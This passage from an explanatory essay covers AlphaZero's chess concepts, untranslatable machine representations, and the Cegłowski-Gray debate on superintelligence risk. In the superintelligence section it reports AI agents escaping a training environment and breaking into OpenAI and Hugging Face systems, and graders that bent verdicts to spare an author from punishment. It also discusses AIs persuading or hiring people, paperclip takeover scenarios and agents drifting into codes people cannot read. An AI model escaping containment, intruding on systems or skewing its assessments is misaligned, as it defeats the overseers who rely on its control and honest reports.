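| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up a queen (usually counted as nine points) for a knight and a bishop (six together). If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would have been losing.

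Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero's concepts often combined known ideas in ways that went against the principles people play by. The grandmaster described part of another plan for the same concept as "not natural". But this player solved two of four puzzles after studying the concept, having solved none of four at first. The concept may have been new to the player, but it seems to have been learnable.

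Schut and colleagues admit they cannot say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster may therefore have learned to recognise the right situations without being able to describe the concept, much as some people learned to point their way out of four-dimensional mazes.

### How much the grandmasters learned

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a more certain result, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have shifted the average) of 0.12. But with that average and that number of rises, falls and unchanged scores, the standard error cannot be below about 0.3.

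The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Some student networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmasters did. The grandmasters may simply have learned that the answers tended to be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that players this strong already look for unusual ideas. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions would show how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

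The scoring also measured agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as playing well. AlphaZero's move is usually better than a person's, but players got no credit for finding an equally good alternative and full credit for choosing its move, even for the wrong reason. The final puzzles were new, though, so nobody could have solved them from memory.

### Identifying a concept without interpreting it

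Pierucci and colleagues use the name *xeno-representation* for a distinction that a model represents and uses, but for which people have no adequate concept. They want to look for these distinctions, which the chess study was unlikely to find. They suggest that researchers could identify one without interpreting it, that is, without saying what it stands for. To identify it, researchers would have to find it reliably, measure when it was active and show that changing it had consistent effects.

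Scientists have done the first without the second before. In 1913, forty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant worked out the order of several genes on a fruit fly's chromosome from how often flies inherited the corresponding traits together.

Pierucci and colleagues imagine a direction in a model that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person might say all four upset an expectation, but the model might be grouping them by something more specific that nobody can put into words.

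This example is invented, like all the others in the paper. In a real network, a direction that responded to both music and law might reflect two familiar concepts that overlap, since networks can pack several concepts into overlapping directions to store more concepts than they have units.

People might eventually come to understand even a genuine xeno-representation. In 1900 nobody had the concept of nuclear fusion, so a network that used it to predict the brightness of stars would have contained a xeno-representation. The same representation would not count as one today, because people now have the concept. Pierucci and colleagues hope that people will eventually understand many of the representations they identify.

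### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that there is room for such concepts. They treat a property of a network as a set of its possible states. For example, "the model is thinking about Paris" would be the set of all states in which it is doing so. If a network had infinitely many states, there would be more such sets than finite descriptions, by the same argument Cantor used for infinite decimals.

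Real networks have a finite number of states, but the number of properties is still enormous. Two units that can each be on or off have four states. A property such as "exactly one unit is on" is either true or false of each state, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 properties. Ten units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits.

Anyone could specify one of these properties with a list of 1,024 yes-or-no answers, one for each state. Hardly any of the properties have a much shorter description. There are fewer than 2^1004 descriptions with under 1,004 binary digits, so at most one property in 2²⁰, or about a million, has a description more than 20 digits shorter than the list.

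The calculation is correct, but it does not show that a trained model uses any concept that people can't understand. A row of ten light switches also has 2^1024 properties, and nobody thinks the switches contain such concepts. Pierucci and colleagues agree that most of these properties are arbitrary, and that only experiments can show which ones a model uses.

A network could not use most of these properties anyway. Suppose a unit in the next layer turns on when a weighted sum of the activations passes some threshold. If it takes input from two on-off units, it can detect 14 of the 16 properties, all except "exactly one unit is on" and its opposite. If it takes input from ten, it can detect fewer than 2^100 of the 2^1024 properties, and ten weights and a threshold are enough to specify each one.

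More layers can detect more properties, but there is a limit. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 that most properties of this kind can be detected only by extremely large circuits. For a thousand on-off units, almost every property would need a circuit with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Any distinction that a real network makes has a finite description, since the network's weights provide one, but nobody can make sense of a description billions of numbers long. Whether people could understand a particular distinction depends on whether it also has a description short enough, or divides into steps small enough, for a person to follow.

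### Where researchers have looked

So far, researchers have mostly found familiar concepts in language models, such as truth, sentiment and grammatical number. Pierucci and colleagues think the search methods may be the reason. Researchers usually choose a concept, collect examples with and without it, and look for a direction that separates them. Even when a computer suggests the directions, people often judge them by whether they can be named. Both methods could therefore miss concepts that people lack.

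Pierucci and colleagues describe one way to look for what these searches miss. One system describes a model's activations in ordinary language, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description. If the rebuilt activations were almost identical to the originals, the originals could contain few concepts that people cannot express. If they were very different, the missing part might be noise or familiar details that the description left out, so researchers would also have to check whether it affected the model's behavior.

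Language models should share many concepts with people, because they learn to predict human writing and developers then train them on human ratings. But this cannot explain why AlphaZero, which trained without human games, learned so many human chess concepts. A more likely reason is that some distinctions, such as whether the king is safe, are useful to any chess player. The more a concept depends on the problem rather than the mind solving it, the more likely people and machines are to share it.

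AI systems that learn to cooperate with each other may have less reason to keep to human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which such systems invented their own codes and performed almost perfectly, although people found the codes hard to interpret. In another experiment, systems that started with human language drifted away from it when researchers rewarded them only for completing a task. But a code that people can't read can still carry ordinary messages. For example, most of the messages the German navy encrypted in the Second World War were about ships and the weather.

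### Whether models come to agree

If there were one best way of representing the world, capable models might all arrive at it, and people might already be part of the way there. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suggest that networks are converging in this way. Photographs and sentences are different records of the same world, so models that learn from either should end up representing that world similarly.

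Researchers can compare two networks by checking which things each represents as similar, since the networks have different units and their activations cannot be compared one by one. Suppose researchers have 1,000 captioned photographs. For each photograph, they find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They then find the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to that photograph's caption, and count how many items the two lists share. If the two models' similarities were unrelated, the lists would overlap by 10/999, or about 1%, on average, so sharing even one item in ten would be about ten times the chance level. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap increased as models became more capable.

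Other measures compare all the distances between items at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that these measures tend to give larger networks higher scores even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives a pair of 30-layer networks 900 chances of a high score.

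To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recalculated the scores and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled captions produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall distances disappeared, but the models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. For instance, two models might both place a wolf near a dog without agreeing on how much closer a wolf is to a dog than a cat is.

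Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match out of many layers can itself make a trend disappear. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in overall distances remained after the correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

Some critics accept that models share structure but doubt what Huh and colleagues infer from it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls the inference from shared structure to an underlying reality unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement between models may come from chance correlations.

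Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could arrive at the same distinction without any person being able to interpret it, so even complete convergence would not show that people could understand what the models had in common. The tests also use photographs and captions made by people, so they reveal little about subjects in which machines surpass human knowledge.

### New words for machine concepts

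In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines overtake people. They suggest closing it by inventing words, as people do with one another. For example, if researchers found a direction that roughly matches "good answer" and called it "good", they could easily forget that the machine's standard may differ from theirs, and a new word would remind them to check.

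Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added made-up words to a small language model called Gemma. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers before processing it. The researchers trained only the numbers for each new word, until using the word in a request produced the kind of answer they wanted. One word, meant to produce single-sentence answers, reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to about two.

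They then asked the model for synonyms of the new word, and it suggested "lack", among others. This seemed wrong, but asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length to 15.8 sentences. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the made-up word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to four. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

Gemma could also generate longer explanations of the new words. When the researchers replaced seven of the words with these explanations, the explanations produced 83% of the intended change on average, compared with 92% for the words themselves.

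Wanting a short answer is familiar to people, though "lack" may be an odd way to ask for one. The researchers had chosen the concept themselves, so the result shows only that models can connect words in ways people don't expect. Another of their words, trained on answers that a stronger model rated as more probable, comes closer to a machine concept. People could use this word to ask for such answers without knowing what made them more probable, which is a modest example of identifying something without interpreting it.

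Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, though perhaps at great length. They argue for new words on practical grounds, since people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. Mathematicians name complicated structures for the same reason. But they say that a new word can succeed only if it stands for something the learner can grasp.

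### Could a mind be wholly untranslatable?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that it makes no sense to speak of a scheme of concepts that is wholly untranslatable into ours. Suppose a stranger makes the same sound whenever it begins to rain. You might guess that the sound means "rain", but only by assuming that the stranger is usually right about the weather. Davidson thought all interpretation depends on assuming that others mostly share our beliefs. If no interpretation ever worked, we would have no reason to think the stranger was speaking a language.

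The same difficulty arises inside a network. Pierucci and colleagues count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and affects what the model does. Anyone who can say what the regularity is has started to translate the representation. If nobody can, something's effects on the model don't show that it represents anything, since damaging a network at random also has effects.

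Someone who shared Nagel's realism would reply that Davidson's argument limits only what we could recognise, because the people Nagel imagines, who have the minds of nine-year-olds, might mistake a lecture on relativity for babble.

Davidson's argument is also less effective against a mind that is mostly familiar but has a few concepts we lack. Pierucci and colleagues expect language models to be like this. Davidson, however, also doubted that partial failures of translation show a difference in concepts. When we cannot make sense of something a person says, they may have a different concept or just a different belief, and he thought nothing forces us to choose one explanation over the other.

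In the chess study, the grandmasters may have acquired new concepts, or they may only have changed their beliefs about when to use old ones. Both descriptions fit, because AlphaZero's plans often combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

The best evidence of closure would be a concept that other minds learned easily but people never learned. Student networks could serve as the other minds. The grandmasters showed no improvement on five of the 13 chess concepts, but they had only four examples of each, limited time and no explanation in words.

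## The argument that superintelligence is a trap for clever people

Grandmasters could study AlphaZero because it exists, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and some critics think the people who fear one have talked themselves into that fear. Maciej Cegłowski, the programmer who gave the example of the cat and the carrier, made this case in Zagreb in October 2016, in a talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". The text is on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* summarized it approvingly in June 2026.

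Cegłowski opens with a fear that proved groundless. In 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release a great deal of energy, and if that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction would spread. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the calculation because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. He thinks nobody understands minds well enough to trust a similar calculation about superintelligence.

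### Six premises and two ways to judge them

Cegłowski's target is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He says its argument needs six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist, so a thinking thing is possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so electronics could in principle do what it does.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and there is no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit.
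4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and could redesign itself without spending years learning everything again.
6. Whatever goals it had, it would want to improve itself.

He illustrates the third premise with the cheetah, which might have seemed as fast as anything could be until people built motorcycles. If all six premises are true, an AI that could design AI as well as people do would design a better one, which would design a better one still, and the process might go far beyond human intelligence before it stopped. Unless its makers had given it human values, the resulting AI might destroy people while pursuing some other goal. The usual example is an AI that runs a paper-clip factory and kills people for the iron in their blood.

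In January 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published Matthew Gray's point-by-point answer, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. Gray thinks the talk lays out Bostrom's argument well but gets the sixth premise slightly wrong. Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would help with many different goals, not that every such mind would want to improve itself.

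Cegłowski judges the argument in two ways, which he illustrates by imagining people in robes who come to your door and tell you a UFO will arrive in two years. You take the inside view if you judge the claim by its arguments. You ask how they know and why the UFO is coming, and after an hour you can't find anything wrong with their answers. You take the outside view if you judge the claim by the people who make it and by the record of similar claims. These people live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in your experience suggests they belong to a cult.

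### What intelligence can do

Cegłowski starts with the inside view and complains that nobody has defined intelligence. Depending on the context, the word can mean reasoning like a human, designing AI, understanding people, using language or predicting the future. He especially doubts that intelligence is like processor speed, so that any sufficiently clever mind could imitate a less clever one. He says that, for all anyone knows, human intelligence is a compromise, and anything much smarter would sink into despair or spend its time in contemplation.

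Gray replies that the argument doesn't need the word. People are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines. Human ancestors built none of these, so evolution cannot have given people a separate faculty for each. Some human abilities must therefore be very general, and a machine with more of them would be better at many things at once, including the planning and invention that win conflicts.

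This deals with the missing definition but not with the doubt about imitation. Gray reads Cegłowski as accusing Bostrom of using one word in two senses, which is a different charge. Evidence from mathematics counts against the idea that human intelligence is a compromise, since AI systems have now proved a conjecture that people had failed to prove for more than 160 years.

Stephen Hawking was brilliant, but he could not have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier. Cegłowski concludes that a superintelligence might be just as helpless with us, especially as it would start out on a server and have to persuade people to do things for it. If the gap in intelligence were big enough, it might not even be able to imitate human thinking, just as we cannot think like a cat. Cegłowski asks whether a greater mind can understand a lesser one, while people who write about the limits of minds usually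 ask whether the lesser can understand the greater.

But owners get cats into carriers every day without thinking like cats, because they can predict that a cat will follow food. Gray says that anyone with enough time could train the cat with rewards. He adds that people are easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and will do things for money. An AI with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat. It would also have an enormous written record of what people think and want, which no one studying cats has.

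Running an AI on a server no longer does much to contain it, either. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents effectively escaped from a training environment meant to keep them apart. They worked out how to coordinate, then broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it. The agents did not have to persuade anyone, so the incident is better evidence that software can act without a body than that it can outwit people in conversation.

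The paper-clip example assumes that a very intelligent mind could have a very simple goal, which is part of what AI researchers call the orthogonality thesis. Cegłowski disagrees because he thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motives. He thinks the AI would be more likely to write poems about paper clips than to destroy the universe. He also gives the example of a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who had little ambition and lay around playing *World of Warcraft*.

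Gray asks the reader to imagine an AI choosing between writing poetry and building a factory. If it ranks plans by how many paper clips it expects from each, it will build the factory, however eloquently someone argues for poetry. Companies that pursue profit also combine a simple aim with very complicated planning. These examples show that such a mind is possible, but not that developers are likely to produce one, and Cegłowski's claim was about what is likely. Gray's stronger objection is that complex motives need not be kind. People have complex motives and have still driven many species to extinction.

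Cegłowski also argues that intelligence belongs to civilisations more than to individual minds. In the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, the castaways include a professor who can make a radio out of coconuts, but they never manage to build a boat. If someone stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, he says, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again.

Gray thinks this helps the other side. Software can copy itself, so a single rack of computers might hold several villages of Einsteins, who would share each new skill immediately and start with all the knowledge people have accumulated. In effect, the machines would be a civilisation of their own. They would still need factories to make anything, and identical copies would have identical blind spots, but neither problem looks permanent.

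Cegłowski expects a young AI to need years of contact with the world and with other people, as even clever children do. Gray replies that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations, about as many as Britain's health service has in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from one year of the service's records would therefore have about 50,000 years of medical experience. A record is less informative than a patient, because the doctor can ask another question or order another test. But with that much experience, an AI could learn less from each case than a doctor does and still learn more overall.

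Cegłowski compares today's understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. Alchemists were careful experimenters who correctly believed that matter consists of tiny particles. But they could not weigh gases accurately, and they built their theories around mercury because it was the only liquid metal they knew. He thinks people are making similar mistakes about the mind without knowing which ones. Gray replies that the mystery of consciousness may have nothing to do with solving problems, so engineers could build a capable machine without resolving it. Developers now train systems that prove famous theorems without fully understanding how the systems do it, which supports Gray. But Cegłowski's comparison is still a reason to doubt confident predictions that a much more capable system would be dangerous, or that it would be harmless.

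### Judging the idea by the company it keeps

Cegłowski says that even people who find the arguments persuasive should hesitate, because of what the idea does to those who believe it. He starts with grandiosity. Bostrom describes future happiness as teardrops of joy that could refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Multiplying numbers like that by tiny probabilities can justify almost anything. A project with one chance in a billion of saving a trillion trillion future lives would save 10¹⁵ lives on average. It would seem to matter more than every hospital on Earth, because 10¹⁵ is over 100,000 times the number of people now alive.

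This is a good objection to that kind of reasoning, but people can fear superintelligence without reasoning that way. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade above 10%. If he is right, the eight billion people alive today are reason enough to worry. Gray answers a different objection, that living at such an important time would be a surprising coincidence. He agrees that it would be, but says that such times have happened before, as when agriculture and industry began, and that enough evidence should convince people they are living in another.

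Cegłowski also calls the belief "Religion 2.0". Believers, he says, imagine an AI that is all-knowing and all-powerful, and either benevolent or a devil. They feel they must act now, and they need money. He counts four ways the AI might make them immortal, including medical nanotechnology and simulations built from scans of dead people's brains. Gray replies that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and that people can tell them apart only by their arguments and results.

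Gray is right that a prediction can resemble religion and still be true. But the resemblance suggests another reason why people might believe the prediction. If an idea would attract followers whether or not it was true, its popularity is little evidence for it.

Cegłowski also claims that the field rewards outlandish ideas. He says enthusiasts find stranger conclusions more credible because they take them as proof that someone had the courage to follow the reasoning to the end. Gray's impression is that wild ideas attract headlines but not researchers or funding, and that the field takes more interest in Bostrom than in futurists like Ray Kurzweil because Bostrom reasons more carefully. Both men are describing what they have seen, and neither offers measurements.

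Cegłowski also says that worrying about AI is "string theory for computer programmers", because it is fun to think about and nobody can test it. People can build beautiful structures of thought from first principles and never find out that they are wrong. Gray concedes that it is "a huge problem" that predictions about advanced AI are hard to test. He says MIRI's remedy is to state ideas precisely enough that someone can point to the mistake on a whiteboard. That would catch mathematical errors, but not false assumptions about the machines people will build.

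### Learning not to trust a good argument

Cegłowski distrusts clever arguments partly because he knows how easily he is persuaded. In his twenties he used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Stories about AI give him the same feeling. He was delighted to find his problem described in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2013).

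As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and thought he was obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he could not believe he had been taken in. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and he kept switching sides for several more rounds. He stopped after reading other cranks, who each seemed to have overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. Noah's flood, for example, could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that his feeling of being convinced was worthless in ancient history, and he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

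His reasoning applies simple probability. Suppose that one in every hundred unorthodox theories is true, and that a skilled author can convince you of 90% of theories, true or false. Of 10,000 theories, you will believe 90 of the 100 true ones and 8,910 of the 9,900 false ones. Only 1% of the theories you believe are true, so you have learned nothing from being convinced. If only 9% of false theories convinced you, you would believe 891 of them, and about 9% of the theories you believed would be true. A convincing argument is evidence only to the extent that true theories convince you more often than false ones do.

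Alexander thinks most people are right not to let anyone argue them into beliefs that sound weird. Very clever people may never learn this caution, because they have rarely met an argument they could not handle. He suggests this may partly explain why so many terrorists have been engineers. But he trusts his own reason on most subjects. He is also glad that some people never learn to distrust theirs, since only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

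Alexander's rule gives Cegłowski less support than it seems to. Alexander could defer to archaeologists who broadly agreed, but someone who tries to do the same with AI will find experts on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". And a reader persuaded first by Bostrom and then by Cegłowski has no more reason to trust the second feeling of being persuaded than the first.

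### The trap, step by step

Cegłowski never sets out the trap as an argument, but his remarks fit together like this:

1. A long abstract argument can convince able reasoners of something false, and they are unusually good at building and defending such arguments.
2. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose mistakes like these.
3. No experiment can yet do so for superintelligence.
4. So many able reasoners would probably come to believe in the danger even if it were not real.
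5. So their conviction is weak evidence that it is real.

The first premise of this argument is partly a question for psychologists, but arithmetic shows one way people can go wrong. Nobody doubts the first of the six premises that Cegłowski attributes to Bostrom. If each of the other five had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the rest, all five would be true about 59% of the time. At 80% each, the figure falls to 33%. Someone who checks the premises one at a time and finds each probable can easily end up too sure of the conclusion, though even a 33% chance of a disaster on this scale would be too high to ignore.

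The third premise was closer to the truth in 2016 than it is now. One critic complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things, but admits in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* that an experiment by Anthropic suggests this might be starting to happen. The researchers had AI models grade transcripts. The models gave positive verdicts about 74% of the time when told that a negative verdict would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, and 3% of the time when told that a positive verdict would. If the models wanted anything, it was apparently to spare the author, which seems closer to the complex motives Cegłowski described than to a single goal such as making paper clips. Researchers still cannot test whether people could control a superintelligence, but they can now test some of the assumptions behind the fear of one.

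The conclusion is only about how much to trust other people's conviction. Gray insists that psychology cannot settle what machines will do. He points out that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost money and should have looked at the physics and engineering instead. He agrees that an odd appearance should count against a claim at first, but thinks it should hardly matter once you have heard the arguments. Similarly, you might doubt a careless-looking stranger's addition until you add up the figures yourself.

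This is good advice for people who can weigh the arguments. Alexander found that he couldn't in ancient history, and Cegłowski fears that he and most of his audience can't when the subject is AI. Gray and Cegłowski therefore mostly don't answer each other, because Gray is writing for people who can tell a good argument from a bad one and Cegłowski is speaking to people who may only think they can. Alexander's experience suggests a way to tell which group you are in. If you read the best case for each of two incompatible views and believe both, you have reason not to rely on your own judgement of the arguments.

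Gray also complains that outside-view arguments work just as well against people who are right. He imagines that Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder, had predicted that he would save a billion lives. People taking the outside view would have dismissed him, because hardly anyone who makes such a prediction is right. Gray overstates his point a little, because if cults are wrong more often than other groups, looking like a cult is some evidence of being wrong. But he is right that a rare mistake can do enormous harm. Dismissing everyone who promises to save a billion lives would be correct almost every time, but it would be a catastrophe if the person dismissed could really do it.

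At the end of his reply, Gray lists five beliefs and says that giving up any one of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One is that a mind can grow more powerful without growing more benevolent. Another is that AI could speed up its own improvement until its progress doubled in closer to weeks than years. Cegłowski offers no such list, so it is harder to know what would change his mind.

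### Later versions

Most recent versions of the argument rely on the outside view. Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, wrote *More Everything Forever* (2025) about the beliefs of technology billionaires. In an interview, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), he calls them true believers who have an almost religious faith that AI will become superintelligent and carry humanity to the stars. He says this faith gives them moral absolution, a sense of meaning and a promise of escape from every limit, including death. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) describes a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything as "a dream, unmoored from reality".

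In Becker's version of the argument, self-interest matters as much as cleverness, because the billionaires' beliefs convince them that what makes them rich is also good for humanity. This is a reason to distrust people who sell AI and promise paradise, but it is less clear how it applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to ban the technology.

Others point to earlier predictions of disaster. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier ways technology was supposed to destroy civilisation, but allows that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. The list is also less reassuring than it looks, because survivors will always find that every past prediction of human extinction has failed.

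In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport warns against mistaking conviction for correctness. He thinks that people who had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived began to ask, after ChatGPT came out, what would happen *when* it did, without ever explaining how anyone would build it. He imagines someone at a bioethics conference giving an hour-long talk about fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker expected anyone to clone one.

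A safety researcher named Steven, who also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, replied in the comments under Newport's essay. He wrote that people certainly should be giving talks about fences if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, the optimists among them expected to succeed in five years and the sceptics in fifteen, and some founders of the field thought the result might kill everyone. Steven thinks the chance of superintelligence within 20 years is about even, and says that people routinely plan that far ahead for a family, retirement or new infrastructure. Dotterrer makes a related point about Newport's podcast in *In Defense of Superintelligence*, arguing that if language models stop improving, superintelligence may take longer to arrive but is not impossible.

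Soon after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in 2025, Newport supported his case by saying that the best coding models struggled to produce anything more advanced than basic demonstrations. By the autumn of 2026, according to Singal, a large and growing share of programmers no longer wrote programs themselves but supervised AI agents that wrote them. Newport was right to ask for evidence of a path to superintelligence, but part of his evidence was out of date within about a year.

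*Prospect*'s essay argues that the real answer to the warnings is about "the framing", not the probabilities. It accuses Silicon Valley of cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, so that journalists believe whatever the builders say about the danger. Building a system does not make someone an expert on how it will affect society, so outsiders should question the builders' figures. But better framing cannot replace those figures, and anyone who thinks 10% is the wrong estimate has to explain why and offer a better one.

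### The same trap in reverse

Clever people can also argue themselves out of a real danger. The first three steps of the trap apply to reassuring arguments as much as to alarming ones, since no experiment has shown that a superintelligence would be harmless. Cegłowski's own case consists largely of analogies with cats, emus, castaways and a lazy roommate, and its humour makes it very persuasive. Its conclusion is also more comfortable than Bostrom's. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. But he says someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, and warns that readers have every incentive to disbelieve such a person.

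The futurist David Wood (2025) brings this charge against Becker in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, saying that Becker "has allowed his intelligence to be subverted" to hide one of humanity's greatest risks. Both men are dismayed by clever people who use the uncertainty in climate forecasts as an excuse to do nothing. Wood accuses Becker of doing the same with AI, by concluding that nobody needs to worry because nobody knows how likely a disaster is. That reasoning would be wrong however dangerous AI is, because not knowing the size of a risk is no reason to think it small.

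Wood also disputes a view he attributes to Becker, that engineers would have to understand the human brain and copy it in detail before they could build a superintelligence. Wood replies that developers now grow AI systems by training them, and do not need to understand a brain or even the finished system. He also objects that Becker dismisses what Bostrom and Elon Musk say about AI because they have said foolish or offensive things on other subjects. But Wood says that so many readers like Becker's book because it feeds their hunger to be scornful of the very rich. This may be true, but it is the same kind of argument he objects to in Becker, and it has no bearing on whether Becker is right about AI.

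## Whether clever people are easier to mislead, and how AI forecasts fared

Wood thinks Becker's intelligence has helped him hide a danger from himself, and Cegłowski thinks something similar about people who fear AI. Psychologists have tested whether intelligent people are easier to mislead. Intelligence might protect people from a bias, have no effect on it, or make it worse. Popular accounts often present evidence that intelligence has no effect as evidence that it makes the bias worse.

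### Ability and bias

More intelligent people do better on most tests of bias. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, recall that almost every bias in their early studies was related to intelligence. Myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence and arguments for what one already believes, is an exception. When people list arguments about a public issue, they usually think of more for their own side. Stanovich and Toplak found that open-minded people, and people who enjoy hard thinking, did this as much as anyone else. Stanovich and Richard West also found that smokers were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and that intelligence did not reduce biases of this kind.

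Clever people therefore have no reason to think they are immune to myside bias, but these results don't suggest that clever smokers are more biased than other smokers.

Some evidence suggests that clever people are worse at noticing their own biases. In 2012 West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described several biases to 482 students and asked how prone they and the average student were to each. Most students thought they were less prone than average, and those with higher test scores showed slightly more of this "bias blind spot". The New Yorker reported the research under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, objects that the researchers themselves said cleverer people are less prone to most biases.

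Able students might therefore have been partly right to rate themselves above average. But students who admitted to a bias were generally no better at avoiding it than those who denied it. The blind spot gives Cegłowski some support, because people who think they are immune to a bias are less likely to check for it, though the blind spot was only weakly linked to ability.

### Reading a table about guns

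The best-known evidence that ability can make a bias worse comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). In 2013 the researchers tested the numeracy (skill with numbers) of 1,111 American adults and showed each of them a table of results from an invented study. Some tables were about a skin cream, and others used the same numbers to compare cities with and without a ban on concealed handguns. People who saw the handgun tables had to say whether the bans went with more crime or less.

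The researchers chose the numbers to be misleading. For example, suppose 200 people who used a cream got better and 100 got worse, while 90 people who didn't use it got better and 10 got worse. Only two thirds of the users got better, compared with nine tenths of the non-users. The cream can still seem to work, because twice as many users got better as got worse, and far more users than non-users got better. In the experiment, 59% of people misread their table.

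Among the most numerate tenth, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% read the gun table correctly. People were more likely to get the gun table right if the correct answer suited their politics. The difference was 25 percentage points for people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points for those who had answered seven correctly. Political bias seemed to grow with numeracy, but the 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could have been very small.

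Even if the increase was real, the experiment didn't show that numerate people made more mistakes. Numeracy helped people a lot when the correct answer suited them and hardly at all when it didn't. That would make numerate people on opposite sides disagree more.

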